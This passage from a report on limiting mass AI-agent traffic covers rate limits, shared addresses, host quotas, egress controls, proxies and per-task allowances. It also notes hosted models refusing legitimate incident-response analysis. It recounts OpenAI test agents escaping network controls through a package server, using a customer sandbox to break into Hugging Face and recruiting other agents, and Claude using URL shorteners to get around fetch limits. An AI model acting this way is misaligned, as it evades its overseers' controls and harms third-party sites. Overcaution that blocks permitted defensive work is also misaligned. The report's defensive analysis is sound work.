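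Automatic rules are safer when their changes are small and expire on their own. A rule might slow a group of sessions for 15 minutes, pause their exports, or require a second login step, and then alert a person. The site can also require human approval before a rule affects more than a set number of established customers. It is reasonable to revoke one token automatically after somebody uses it to reach a decoy, but a person should decide whether to replace every credential in the company.

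OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describes a similar division in *The Defender's Window*. OpenAI increasingly connects its detections to "bounded automated responses", while people remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest impact. Brockman advises other companies to start with AI that only summarises evidence and recommends an action, and to let it do more as they gain confidence in it.

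The person who receives the alert also needs the authority to act. The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem recommends deciding in advance who may shut down a company's own AI agents, and a website's operator could also decide who may shut down its login page or data exports. Otherwise a responder may spend the first hour looking for a manager to approve the shutdown.

### When hosted models refuse to help

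The refusals that led Hugging Face to analyse its attack log with GLM-5.2 were also false positives. noze reports that the models that refused were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, and that their filters treated analysing an attack the same as launching one. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini (2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*) that a company can't have its tools "refusing to examine malicious payloads" during an incident.

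Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and the study of malicious software among the benign uses that Fable 5's filters should allow. But it set a wide "safety margin", so a request must look very clearly safe to get through. This margin is wider than for earlier models, and Anthropic acknowledged that it would block more harmless requests. When the model came out in June, the company had already called its safeguards "still stricter than would be ideal", SC Media reported.

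Anthropic faced the same trade-off as a website deciding whom to block. Its filter has little evidence of who is sending attack commands or why. Blocking fewer of these commands would help honest responders, but also attackers who claim to be responders. Hugging Face said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Both companies let users avoid the problem by proving who they are. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme existed by April 2026, when OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named its first participants. After the break-in, OpenAI added Hugging Face to the programme and urged other defenders to apply (OpenAI, 2026).

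Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated on 6 October 2026, has a Defense Access tier that covers incident response and malware analysis. Individuals can apply as well as organisations. They have to verify their identity, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. It warns that some blocks on permitted work may remain.

Two days is too long to wait during an attack, so a company has to apply beforehand and test the model on real attack data. Participants must also normally let Anthropic retain data from their use, whereas running a model on the company's own servers keeps stolen credentials in-house. Evron concludes that defenders can't rely on hosted models alone, and advises budgeting for the computing an investigation uses.

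Even when a model helps, its conclusions can be wrong. The July log contained agents' musings and invented results alongside real commands. Lee advises rebuilding from clean copies instead of reconstructing an attack path that may be partly fictional.

### Shared addresses

Mistakes fall more heavily on people who share an IP address. There are too few IPv4 addresses for every home and phone, so many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address. This is called carrier-grade network address translation, or CGNAT, and the customers usually don't know about it. If 256 households share an address and a site allows that address 60 requests a minute, each household's share is about one request every four minutes.

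Giotsas and Fayed measured the effect for Cloudflare in *One IP address, many users* (2025). They trained a classifier on about 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 VPN and proxy addresses, and 900,000 addresses with a single subscriber. The classifier was 98% accurate on addresses outside its training data.

Cloudflare's customers rate-limited CGNAT addresses three times as often as other addresses. Request volume is a more likely reason than bots. CGNAT addresses send proportionally 16 times as many requests as unshared addresses, according to slides from the Multi-Service Networking Workshop (2025). The median share of bot requests was almost the same, at 4.8% for CGNAT addresses and 4.7% for the rest, and the average was lower for CGNAT, at 7% compared with 13.1%.

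Much of Africa, Central Asia and Southeast Asia relies on these shared addresses. Organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks of IPv4 addresses decades ago, so providers in regions that came online later have fewer addresses per person. Setting the same limit on every address therefore slows down users in Nigeria more often than users in Canada.

Blocklists cause a similar problem. If 1% of households have a hijacked device, an address shared by 256 households has a 92% chance of including at least one. In May 2025, the operator of a small internet provider asked in *Sudden surge in CGNAT blacklisting* (Miller, 2025) why blocklists had labelled many of its shared addresses as VPNs or proxies. Each address served 32 to 256 customers. Other addresses with as many customers were unaffected, and the operator could not explain why.

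A site can reduce the harm by giving known shared addresses a higher limit, but a campaign behind the same address can then send more requests too. Counting requests by account or signed cookie helps returning customers without raising everyone's limit. Where people have IPv6, the site can usually tell households apart.

### Privacy tools, disabled users and AI assistants

VPN users also share addresses with strangers. Some use a VPN to get around censorship, so a block can cut off people with few alternatives. Some privacy browsers hide or alter the traits used in fingerprinting, which can look like an attempt to disguise a bot.

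Disabled people can also resemble agents. Someone who navigates with a keyboard and a screen reader may never move a mouse, and dictation software can enter a whole sentence at once. Detectors look for these traits. If the site then shows a visual CAPTCHA, a blind person can't get past it without a working alternative.

A low overall error rate can hide this. Suppose 1% of the site's visitors use assistive technology, and the detector wrongly flags one in five of them. Even with an overall false-flag rate of only 0.5%, those visitors would number 20,000 a day and make up 40% of all false flags. To notice the problem, the site would have to test its detector with people who use assistive technology and give blocked visitors a way to complain that doesn't involve the same CAPTCHA.

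Defenders increasingly mistake legitimate AI assistants for attackers. Cloudflare observes that new kinds of client don't behave as web browsers historically did. Evron reports that at Hugging Face, customers' agents resemble attackers even when they use the platform normally. If such a company treated all agent-like behaviour as hostile, it would block some of its own customers. It can more safely restrict what a new agent may do, for instance by letting it download public files but not run code.

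### Sites without a security team

A campaign is often obvious on a small site because normal activity there is so low. On the German wiki, a simple limit on total edits would have been enough, without any bot detector.

For most small sites, a few hours of preparation will probably help more than a sophisticated detector:

- **Turn off what nobody uses.** An old wiki can become read-only, and a shop that never uses its data export can remove it.
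- **Set a limit on each sensitive function as a whole.** The owner can look up the busiest normal day for new accounts, edits or password resets, set the limit at several times that number, and get an email when the site reaches it.
- **Use the protection that a hosting or network company already offers.** Cloudflare includes AI Labyrinth in its free plan, with a single switch to turn it on. Its free bot blocking missed most agents in the tests described earlier, so it should not be the only defence.
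- **Keep a list of every password and key, with instructions for replacing each one.** A recent backup, stored where the website's own credentials can't delete it, lets the owner rebuild without having to work out everything an intruder changed.
- **Write down whom to call.** That may be the hosting company, the developer who built the site or a security firm.

AI can help with the preparation. Brockman, OpenAI's president, asked a publicly available OpenAI model to assess a simple personal website, and it found 13 issues in about 15 minutes. Many were probably not exploitable on their own. The model then spent about an hour fixing them, partly by changing settings in the owner's Cloudflare account. Brockman is not a neutral source, and a test on one simple site is weak evidence of how well this would work for an online shop. An owner who tries this should make a backup first and check each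 change to logins or payments.

During an attack, an owner without staff may need a blunter response than a large company would. Closing registration overnight is usually better than deleting thousands of posts by hand while agents write new ones. An owner who can't handle an intrusion can hire a security firm, and OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a programme that gives security firms access to its defensive models for their customers' incidents. The owner doesn't have to apply for access, but still has to find and pay the firm.

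## What could compute and network providers do to limit fan-out?

A company that rents out computing power knows which customer started 1,000 machines at nine o'clock and where those machines send their traffic, but usually not what they request there. Website operators can see which page each visitor requests but rarely know who is behind the visitors.

### What a host can see

Modal, E2B and Daytona rent out sandboxes, often to companies that run AI agents. DigitalOcean rents out whole virtual machines. Each host can link every machine to a customer account and a payment method, and can log the time, size and destination of each outgoing connection.

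Encryption hides most other details of the traffic from the provider. The opening message of an encrypted connection usually names the site, and Modal's *Networking and security* explains that Modal uses this name to enforce a customer's list of permitted sites. Modal does not decrypt the traffic, so it does not see the page address or the content. In the password-reset example, Modal could see 1,200 sandboxes connecting to the same site, but not that they were all requesting the reset page.

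A host can also decrypt traffic. For example, if a customer limits a sandbox to certain domains, Daytona decrypts the traffic to those domains to check where each request is going, according to Daytona's *Network Limits (Firewall)*. Decrypting every customer's traffic to look for campaigns would be much harder to justify, because it would expose passwords, medical records and business data from thousands of honest customers. Most of the useful controls don't require it, because they need only a count of machines and connections.

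The host also can't tell whom its customer is working for. If the customer is an agent platform, 5,000 sandboxes that visit one shop may serve 5,000 different shoppers. If an operator divides a campaign among several hosts, each host sees only its own part.

### Quotas and caps

Hosts commonly limit how many machines a customer can run at once. DigitalOcean's *Resource Limits for Teams and Products* says the limits are there to manage capacity and risk and to share resources fairly. Higher limits cost money; for example, DigitalOcean's *How to View Resource Limits for Teams* lists a prepayment of $50 for the second of its five tiers and $4,000 for the fifth.

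The table compares DigitalOcean's limits with those on Modal's price list and in E2B's *Billing & limits*. Customers also pay for the computing they use.

| Host | Smallest plan | Largest standard plan | Smallest-plan accounts needed for 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | 250 containers, free | 10,000 containers, $250 a month | 4 |
| E2B | 20 sandboxes, free | 1,100 sandboxes, $1,150 a month | 50 |
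| DigitalOcean | 3 virtual machines, no prepayment | 100 virtual machines, $4,000 prepaid | 334 |

The last column overstates the difficulty, because one machine can run several sessions. A virtual machine with enough memory might run dozens.

The computing is cheap. At Modal's prices, 1,000 sandboxes of the smallest size cost about $21 an hour. A sandbox that size can run a script that sends plain requests, but not a full browser. Modal gives each free account $30 of credit a month, so four free accounts could run 1,000 such sandboxes for almost six hours. The operator would still have to pay for the language model.

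A cap on concurrent sandboxes limits fan-out directly, but it doesn't limit how many sandboxes a customer uses one after another. A free E2B account can start one sandbox a second. If each runs for 20 seconds, the account never has more than 20 running at a time but uses 3,600 in an hour. If every new sandbox also got a new IP address, the traffic to a website would appear to come from 3,600 visitors. To limit this, hosts also have to cap new sandboxes per hour.

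Quotas work better when a customer can't multiply them by opening more accounts. A host can apply one quota to all accounts that share a payment card or phone number, and raise it gradually as the customer builds a record. In August 2025, Daytona limited customers who had verified only an email address to 10 processor cores. They could get 100 by adding a payment card, $25 and a GitHub account, and 250 by verifying a business email address and a phone number and paying $500.

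Low quotas inconvenience some honest customers. For example, a research group that needed 1,000 sandboxes for an afternoon would have to ask for them in advance.

### Outbound traffic closed by default

A sandbox that can't reach the internet can't take part in a campaign against a website, but many sandboxes start with open access. Modal lets a new sandbox connect to any public address, and E2B's *Internet access* describes the same default. Vercel gives its sandboxes unrestricted access unless the customer sets a policy. All three leave it to customers to restrict the traffic.

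Some sandboxes restrict internet access by default. Docker's *Policies* describes sandbox software that blocks outgoing web traffic unless a rule allows it. Daytona restricts customers in its two lowest tiers to a list of essential services, such as software libraries and AI models, and these customers can't override the restriction for individual sandboxes. Customers in the higher tiers get full internet access by default.

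Closed access suits agents that write and test code, since they may need the internet only at the start, to install software. Modal lets a customer narrow a sandbox's access while it is running. The new rules take effect immediately and cut connections they no longer allow. An agent that compares prices across the web can't work from a short list of sites, so the host has to rely on other controls for customers who run such agents.

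A list of permitted sites also does not protect the sites on it. Daytona's essential services, for example, include Hugging Face and several large cloud storage services. E2B warns that when many sites share the same infrastructure, allowing access to one can also allow access to others.

On 9 July, an agent in OpenAI's test environment tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls refused the connection. The agent then reached the internet through the package server, which it was allowed to use. OpenAI has since limited its research machines to a small set of approved destinations and placed them behind independent firewalls that the machines can't reconfigure. It also monitors the approved connections for unusual volumes of traffic.

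### A count for each destination

For customers with open access, a host can count connections by customer and destination. If all 1,200 sessions in the password-reset example run in one customer's sandboxes, the host can see that this customer is sending 12,000 requests a minute to one small site.

The count might be lower, because one connection can carry many requests. If each session sends its ten requests over one connection, the host counts only 1,200 connections. The host should therefore also count how many of the customer's machines contact the same site. It is unusual for 1,200 machines to connect to the same shop within a minute, however many requests each sends.

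The limit has to depend on the destination. An extra 1,200 connections a minute would barely change the traffic to a large storage service, but it would be a large jump for a shop that normally gets five a minute from all the host's customers combined. Some customers have good reasons to send heavy traffic to one site, such as a shop testing whether its own servers can cope with a sale. The host could ask that customer to prove control of the site, for instance by placing a code on it, and then lift the limit for that site alone.

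An operator can split the work among ten hosting providers, so that each counts only a tenth of the traffic. A provider's limit on each customer is still much harder to evade than a website's limit on each IP address, because the operator needs new customer accounts instead of new addresses.

### Addresses that sites can report

When a website finds a campaign, it can report the source addresses to the host. This works best if each customer has its own stable outbound address. The site's ordinary rate limiter could then count all of that customer's sandboxes together, and the site could block the address without affecting other customers. If many customers share a changing pool of addresses, the host needs the exact time and other connection details to work out whose sandbox sent a request.

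Modal offers a fixed outbound address only on its paid plans, and customers have to set it up. DigitalOcean lets new customers reserve up to three IPv4 addresses and top-tier customers up to 75, which limits how many stable identities one account can have. IPv4 addresses are too scarce to give every free account its own, but a host could give each customer a block of IPv6 addresses. A stable address also reduces privacy, because different sites can recognise the same customer by it.

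The report then has to reach someone who can act on it. At 12,000 requests a minute, a campaign makes 1.4 million requests in two hours and 17 million in a day. If the campaign lasts only an hour, even a host that responds in two hours will be too late to stop it.

Fast responses would help more with long campaigns. A moderator of the German wiki found the agents' messages two weeks before the busiest period. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud. If Microsoft had received a report that day and passed it to its customer, OpenAI, within a day or two, OpenAI might have stopped the agents before they made most of their edits.

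OpenAI now aims to notify its staff within 30 minutes when monitoring finds worrying behaviour by its own agents. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A commercial host would have to be more careful, since it would be pausing someone else's business. A shop could also send false reports to get a competitor's machines shut down.

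A host could reduce that risk by checking that a complaint came from the site's owner and then blocking only the customer's traffic to that site. A false report would then do little harm, because the owner could have refused the traffic anyway. The host could reserve full suspension for customers that several unrelated sites had reported.

### The relay at Modal, July 2026

The agents attacked Hugging Face from a sandbox belonging to a Modal customer who was running CyberGym, a set of hacking exercises. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, the customer's application let anyone on the internet compile and run code without logging in. The agents took control inside the customer's container but did not breach Modal's platform or reach other customers' work. Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, gave the same account to Nolan (2026) in *The runaway OpenAI models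 that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*.

The agents first ran code in the customer's application at 08:30 UTC on 9 July, and by that evening they could run commands in the container as its administrator. They used the container to pass requests to other services and, on 12 July, to download a 731-megabyte private file from Hugging Face. That night they used a stolen key to connect the container to Hugging Face's internal network.

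The agents first obtained credentials from Hugging Face's server 44 hours after they first ran code at Modal. During that time, Modal or its customer could in principle have stopped them from using Modal as a base for the break-in. The table shows what each control would probably have done.

| Control | Probable effect on the relay |
|---|---|
| Quota for new accounts | None, because the agents used an existing customer's application |
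| Cap on concurrent sandboxes | Little, because the agents needed a base, not many machines |
| Outbound traffic closed by default | No relay to Hugging Face, unless the customer or the host had permitted that site |
| Count for each destination | Little, because the volume was low and many AI programs use Hugging Face |
| Stable outbound address | Easier for Hugging Face to trace the base after noticing the attack |
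| Abuse desk that acts within hours | Loss of the base after a report, but Hugging Face noticed the attack late |
| Identity check | None, because the customer was genuine |

Closing outbound traffic looks like the best of these. Modal says its sandboxes don't accept unauthenticated visitors by default, so the customer must have chosen to allow them. But Modal leaves outbound access open by default, and the customer would have had to turn it off. A program that only compiles and tests submitted code probably needs very few outside connections. A default like Daytona's would still have let the agents reach Hugging Face, which is on Daytona's list of essential services.

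A login requirement might have kept the agents out, but they had shared a key for CyberGym on their message board that morning, so they might have been able to log in. Modal advises customers to require a login for anything public, accept connections only from known addresses and restrict outgoing traffic to what the program needs.

The campaign might have continued without this base, because the agents could also send requests through OpenAI's package server and through public web-testing and screenshot services. In an unrelated test in May, OpenAI's agents had used exposed credentials to set up a small web proxy on Hugging Face's hosting service. Any service that runs code or fetches pages for its users can become a relay, so limits at sandbox hosts cover only some of the routes.

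### Identity checks for customers

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would have collected details such as names, addresses and means of payment, and reported foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department could have exempted companies with strong programmes against abuse.

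The department had not finalised the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for its reporting requirements on AI training. The identity checks were based on a 2021 order, which the revocation did not affect.

The main argument for identity checks is that they make it harder for one customer to get around a quota by opening several accounts. A host can also recognise a banned operator who opens another account, and investigators have someone to look for after an attack. None of this requires the host to read the customer's traffic.

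However, criminals can buy stolen identities, so the check mostly adds a cost. Suppose a usable identity costs $20 and each session runs in its own container. If the host allows each customer 10,000 containers, one identity is enough for a campaign of 1,000 sessions. If it allows only 20 containers, the operator needs 50 identities and pays $1,000. Identity checks therefore do little to limit fan-out unless the quotas are also fairly low.

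An operator can also move to a host in a country without such a rule. Websites could set tighter limits on traffic from hosts that don't check their customers, but this would affect those hosts' honest customers too. A rule that covers only foreign customers would miss domestic operators, including an American company whose agents get out of control, and OpenAI would have passed any identity check anyway.

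Honest customers have reasons to object as well. If dozens of small hosts keep copies of passports, thieves have more places to steal them from. A dissident may not be able to rent a server safely under a real name. The checks also take time and money, which matters more to a student who wants to spend $3 than to a bank. Requiring a business email address, as Daytona does, can exclude people who work on their own.

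Hosts could compromise by linking the checks to the amount of access a customer wants. An email address could be enough for a few sandboxes with restricted internet access, and the host could ask for proof of identity only when a customer wants hundreds of sandboxes with open access. Most students would never have to prove their identity.

### Residential proxies

An operator who rents machines from a careful host can still hide them from websites by sending their traffic through residential proxies. This also distorts the host's count of connections to each destination, because they appear to go to the proxy company instead of the target website. The host may recognise the addresses of large proxy companies, but some customers use their services for legitimate work.

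Proxy companies get household IP addresses by putting their software on people's devices. Some devices come with the software already installed, and on others people unknowingly install it along with an app.

In January 2026, Google acted against IPIDEA, one of the largest of these networks. It took legal action to seize the domains that controlled the devices and set up automatic protection for Android users (Reuters, *Google disrupts large residential proxy network*, 2026). It also took down domains that advertised the service (Fisher, *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network*, 2026). In one week that month, Google had seen more than 550 threat groups use IPIDEA's addresses (Help Net Security, *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*).

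Google believed it had seriously damaged IPIDEA, but it also said the industry was growing quickly and the industry's networks overlapped. Two weeks later, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) called on policymakers to respond to the threat.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google's Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (2026) explains that when proxy operators lose many of their own devices, they start buying capacity from competitors and reselling it. Their customers can therefore carry on much as before.

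On 2 July, Google took action with the FBI, the network company Lumen and others against a second network, NetNut, which Google estimated had at least two million devices. Google disabled accounts that NetNut used to control devices, and Android's built-in protection disabled apps containing NetNut's software. Other proxy brands resold NetNut's network under their own names, so the effect may extend beyond NetNut's own customers. Google believes the operation reduced the pool of available devices by millions, but does not report how much the price of an address rose.

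Takedowns can help by raising the price of addresses, but operators will probably not run out of them, because a campaign needs only a small part of the supply. The example campaign that changed address every five minutes used 12,000 addresses in an hour, or 0.6% of a network with two million devices. If Google removed nine tenths of the devices, the campaign would still need only 6% of the rest.

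Internet providers could block the servers that control these devices, as Google urges. They could also warn households whose televisions or streaming boxes connect to those servers. Providers would need to check connections against a list of known control servers, but not read what people send.

### Who pays for the harm

A host earns money from every machine in a campaign, while the website pays for the extra traffic and the clean-up. The host therefore has little direct reason to ask why a customer wants more machines. E2B sells 500 additional sandboxes for $500 a month and says the higher limit applies as soon as the customer buys it. This is convenient for honest customers but leaves no time for a review.

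Traffic charges don't discourage campaigns either. Modal's free plan includes one tebibyte of outgoing traffic a month, enough for about 550 million requests at two kilobytes each.

Quotas on new accounts save hosts money, because criminals use up free credit and pay with stolen cards. But a criminal who pays reliably causes the host no such loss. If customers can lift a quota by paying, it protects the host from unpaid bills more than it protects other people's websites.

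Keeping records also costs money and mainly benefits the victims. Modal keeps logs for one day on its free plan and 30 days on its $250 plan. With one-day retention, logs from the first hours of the July relay would have been deleted before Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July. A host could keep a basic record of connections, without their contents, for longer so that it can still respond to a late report.

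Websites can put some pressure on hosts. If a host's customers often cause trouble, sites can set a tight rate limit on all traffic from its network, and its honest customers will complain or leave. This works less well when the host rents its machines from a large cloud company, because its traffic then shares a network with thousands of unrelated businesses.

A law could make hosts pay for damage that continues after they receive a credible report and fail to act. Hosts would then have a financial reason to staff their abuse desks at weekends, but they might also suspend honest customers to avoid claims. The law could limit that risk by requiring a host only to stop traffic to the site that complained. It would also have to cover hosts of every size, or campaign operators would move to the exempt ones.

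## What could model developers and agent frameworks do to limit fan-out?

A company that builds agent software can record which agents belong to the same task, which a host or website usually has to guess. It could use that record to set one limit for all the agents on a task. Most agent software limits each agent separately, so the combined limit grows with the number of agents.

### How one task becomes a thousand agents

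An agent framework is the software that carries out a model's decisions and returns the results to it. Suppose a framework lets each agent start ten others, down to three levels below the first. One task can then produce

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111

agents. In general, if each agent may start *b* others and there are *d* levels below the first, the total is (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1).

If each agent can start ten others, through three levels below the first agent, a limit of one request a second per agent still permits 1,111 requests a second, or about four million an hour. Even if the agents on the upper levels only wait for results, the 1,000 at the bottom can send 1,000 requests a second. Removing one level reduces the total from 1,111 agents to 111. Keeping all three levels but letting each agent start only five others reduces it to 156.

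Many frameworks limit how many turns each agent can take, where a turn is one response from the model and the actions that follow from it. But 1,111 agents with ten turns each can take 11,110 turns in total. A single turn can also start a script that sends thousands of requests, so a limit on turns doesn't limit traffic.

A spending cap limits how many pages agents can fetch, but not how fast they fetch them. If each page costs one cent in model fees, a cap of $100 pays for 10,000 pages, which 1,111 agents could fetch in nine seconds. The user loses at most $100, while a small shop's website may get a day's traffic in those nine seconds.

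Agents can also recruit others that are already running. In the Hugging Face attack, an agent that called itself PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments to agents that OpenAI had started for other tests. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. A cap on subagents would not have prevented this, because the recruits were already running. The only limit on how many could join was the number of agents OpenAI had launched, which was in the tens of thousands.

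### One allowance for the whole task

A framework can give the whole task a single allowance for each website. The original task gets a number, every agent below it inherits that number, and all web requests go through a function like this one:

```
function fetch(url, task):
    site = registered_domain(url)
    wait_for_token(task.root_id, site)   # shared by all agents on this task
    wait_for_token("platform", site)     # shared by all tasks on the platform
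    response = send(url, follow_redirects = false)
    if response.status == 429:
        pause(task.root_id, site, response.retry_after)
    if response is a redirect:
        return fetch(response.location, task)
    return response
```

Each wait takes one token from a token bucket. If the first bucket gains one token a second, the 1,111 agents can together send one request a second to any one shop, so each agent gets a turn about every 18 minutes. Adding agents no longer speeds up copying that shop's site. The same task could still compare prices at 1,000 shops at once, sending one request a second to each.

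A limit of one request a second makes large jobs on one site much slower. Copying a catalogue of 100,000 pages would take 28 hours instead of 90 seconds. A big retailer could easily handle more requests than that, so the framework should raise the limit for sites that publish a higher one.

The function checks redirects separately because they may lead to another site. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used URL shorteners, which forward a short address to a longer one, to get around limits in its fetch tool. The operator of one shortener, da.gd, contacted Anthropic, according to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026). A limiter that checked only the first address would count such a request against the shortener instead of the destination site.

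An agent that can run commands can write its own download program and never call this function. The limit therefore has to apply at the egress point, outside the agent's sandbox. A company that runs agents in its own cloud can do this. On a user's laptop, the limit mostly works for agents that have no reason to avoid it.

The second bucket limits the combined requests that separate tasks send to the same site. If 5,000 customers send assistants to one shop, the shop could receive 5,000 requests a second, because each task has its own allowance. A platform-wide limit of 50 a second would spread their first requests over 100 seconds. The platform could also fetch a public product page once every ten seconds and give all its users the copy, though this doesn't work for shopping baskets or checkouts.

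A shared cache protects a site only if it blocks requests that would change the site. OpenAI's research agents could reach some web content through a central cache. According to OpenAI, agents sent write requests through it on 26 May and created a repository on Hugging Face with exposed user tokens.

Shared limits work best against heavier traffic than OpenAI's agents produced in either of their 2026 campaigns. On the German wiki, the agents averaged one edit every 47 seconds in their busiest week. They were working on separate questions, so each would have had its own task allowance. A platform-wide limit of ten edits an hour to any one site would have cut that week's 13,000 edits to 1,680, but only if the limiter could detect edits sent through requests that looked like reads, which the wiki accepted. The attack on Hugging Face involved fewer than three actions a minute and relied on stolen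 credentials, so restricting what the agents could reach would have mattered more than restricting their speed.

### What crawlers have long done

Crawler developers have limited how often they send requests to each site since the 1990s. Martijn Koster's *Guidelines for Robot Writers* (1993) advised that fetching one page a minute was much better than one a second. After downloading a page, Mercator, a research crawler from the late 1990s, waited ten times as long as the download had taken before contacting that server again. It waited two seconds after a 0.2-second download, but 30 seconds if an overloaded server took three. An agent framework could copy this rule without knowing how much traffic a site can handle.

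Koster also asked developers to include an email address in each request's From header. The current HTTP standard still recommends this for automated clients, though many crawlers instead link to a page that explains what they do. An agent that uses an ordinary browser usually sends only the browser's name. The moderator of the German wiki saw thousands of invented names but had no contact address.

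### Whom the default settings protect

Defaults matter because many users never change them. The table covers three toolkits for building agents (OpenAI's Agents SDK, LangGraph and CrewAI), two coding agents (OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code), Anthropic's web-fetching tool for developers, and the crawler toolkit Scrapy. The settings come from the products' documentation in 2025, or early 2026 for the coding agents, and may have changed since.

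| Software | Default | Main beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns in a run | The user, if an agent gets stuck in a loop |
| LangGraph | 25 steps in a run | The user, for the same reason |
| CrewAI | 20 rounds before an agent must answer | The user, for the same reason |
| Codex | Six subagents at once, one level deep | The user, and websites indirectly |
| Claude Code, unattended | No limit on turns or spending unless the user sets one | The user, if set |
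| Anthropic's fetch tool | No limit on fetches unless the developer sets one | The user, and websites indirectly, if set |
| Scrapy, new projects | One request at a time to each site, with a one-second delay | Websites |

Codex's limits would prevent the tree of 1,111 agents. Its documentation justified the depth limit by saying that repeated fan-out can add cost, delay and load on the user's computer, but did not mention other people's websites. None of the agent settings in the table limits how fast a task may send requests to one site.

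Developers can also restrict Anthropic's fetch tool to a list of domains. As Willison explained when the tool came out in September 2025, this guards against data theft in which instructions on a malicious page get Claude to put private information into a URL and visit it. The list also keeps agents away from all other sites, but it doesn't limit how often they visit the listed ones.

Framework developers have good reason to limit spending, because their users complain about unexpected bills. Limiting requests to each site, however, slows those users down and mainly benefits people who are not customers. Scrapy adopted such a limit anyway. Until 2025, its new projects allowed eight simultaneous requests to each domain with no delay, and they now start with a limit of one request a second. The change did not affect existing projects, and each Scrapy program counts only its own requests, so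 100 copies can still send 100 requests a second. To prevent this, an agent framework would need one request counter shared by all its machines.

### What a model provider can see across accounts

A company that hosts a model receives every prompt and usually the result of each action, because the model needs that result to choose the next step. The company knows which account and payment method each customer uses, so it can link agents that reach a website through different hosts and proxies. It can't see what a script does after an agent starts it, except for the output the agent reads. If an operator uses two providers, each sees only part of the campaign.

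Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the largest published example of a provider linking accounts. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The target was Anthropic's own service rather than a third party's website, but the company had to solve the same problem of linking accounts that looked unrelated.

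| Company | Exchanges | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request metadata, infrastructure and timing that matched its product plans |

The accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. Anthropic does not say how long the campaigns lasted, but over two months that would be about 11 a day, which is ordinary use. But Moonshot's hundreds of accounts must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

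A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Many honest customers might send something similar. Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

Companies that resell access to Claude made the accounts used for distillation harder to find. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Moonshot also used several types of account, which made its activity look less like a single operation.

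These cases show that a provider can find large coordinated groups, but not how reliably. Anthropic did not publish how many accounts it wrongly suspected, how many campaigns it may have missed or how soon it noticed the ones it found. It also competes with the accused companies and used the case to argue for export controls on chips. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but only after millions of exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

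Anthropic has since built tools to detect coordinated accounts and tightened checks on education, research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had exploited most often. It also shares technical signs of these campaigns with other AI companies and cloud providers, which could help them detect operators who split their work among several providers.

A provider that suspects one operator is behind 200 linked accounts could make them share one customer's allowance until somebody checks them, instead of banning them all. Any honest customers in the group would get slower service but keep their accounts, and the operator would lose most of the benefit of having so many.

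Looking for such groups means analysing every user's prompts, including those about their health or legal problems. A provider could start with payment details, timing and request counts, and read conversations only when these suggest coordination.

### Identifiers and a place to report incidents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, much as each aircraft has a registration number. Anyone dealing with the instance could use the identifier to look up information such as who is responsible for it. One reason it gives is that people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system, as was the case for the German wiki's moderator.

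*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also proposes systems for reporting incidents. A site could send the agent's identifier and the time of the problem to the company that runs the agent, which could then find the task, stop it and check whether its other agents are doing the same thing. An agent identifier, unlike the platform name that Web Bot Auth provides, would let the platform stop one task without cutting off its other customers.

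To help limit fan-out, the identifier has to identify the task as well as the agent. If 1,111 agents working on one task present 1,111 unrelated identifiers, the site can't tell that they belong together and has to go back to counting addresses.

The main objection is privacy. Websites can use a number that stays the same everywhere to follow the agent's user, as they can with a separate signing key for each customer. *Visibility into AI Agents*, an earlier paper by Chan and other colleagues, discusses this risk and the power that such records could give to the companies and governments holding them.

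A platform could avoid much of the tracking by giving agents codes that change with each site, like Cloudflare's scrambled account identifiers, and with each task. All the agents on one task would show a shop the same code, so the shop could count or block them together. The platform would still know which user started the task, and a court could order it to reveal this. A reseller who started 1,000 separate tasks would get 1,000 codes, so the platform would have to look for linked accounts itself.

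### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

After the July break-in, OpenAI limited its research machines to approved destinations and barred its riskiest test agents from the live internet, including indirect routes through other services. Those agents can use only a cached web service, and only where a test needs it. Other research agents may fetch live pages through that service if OpenAI approves the case.

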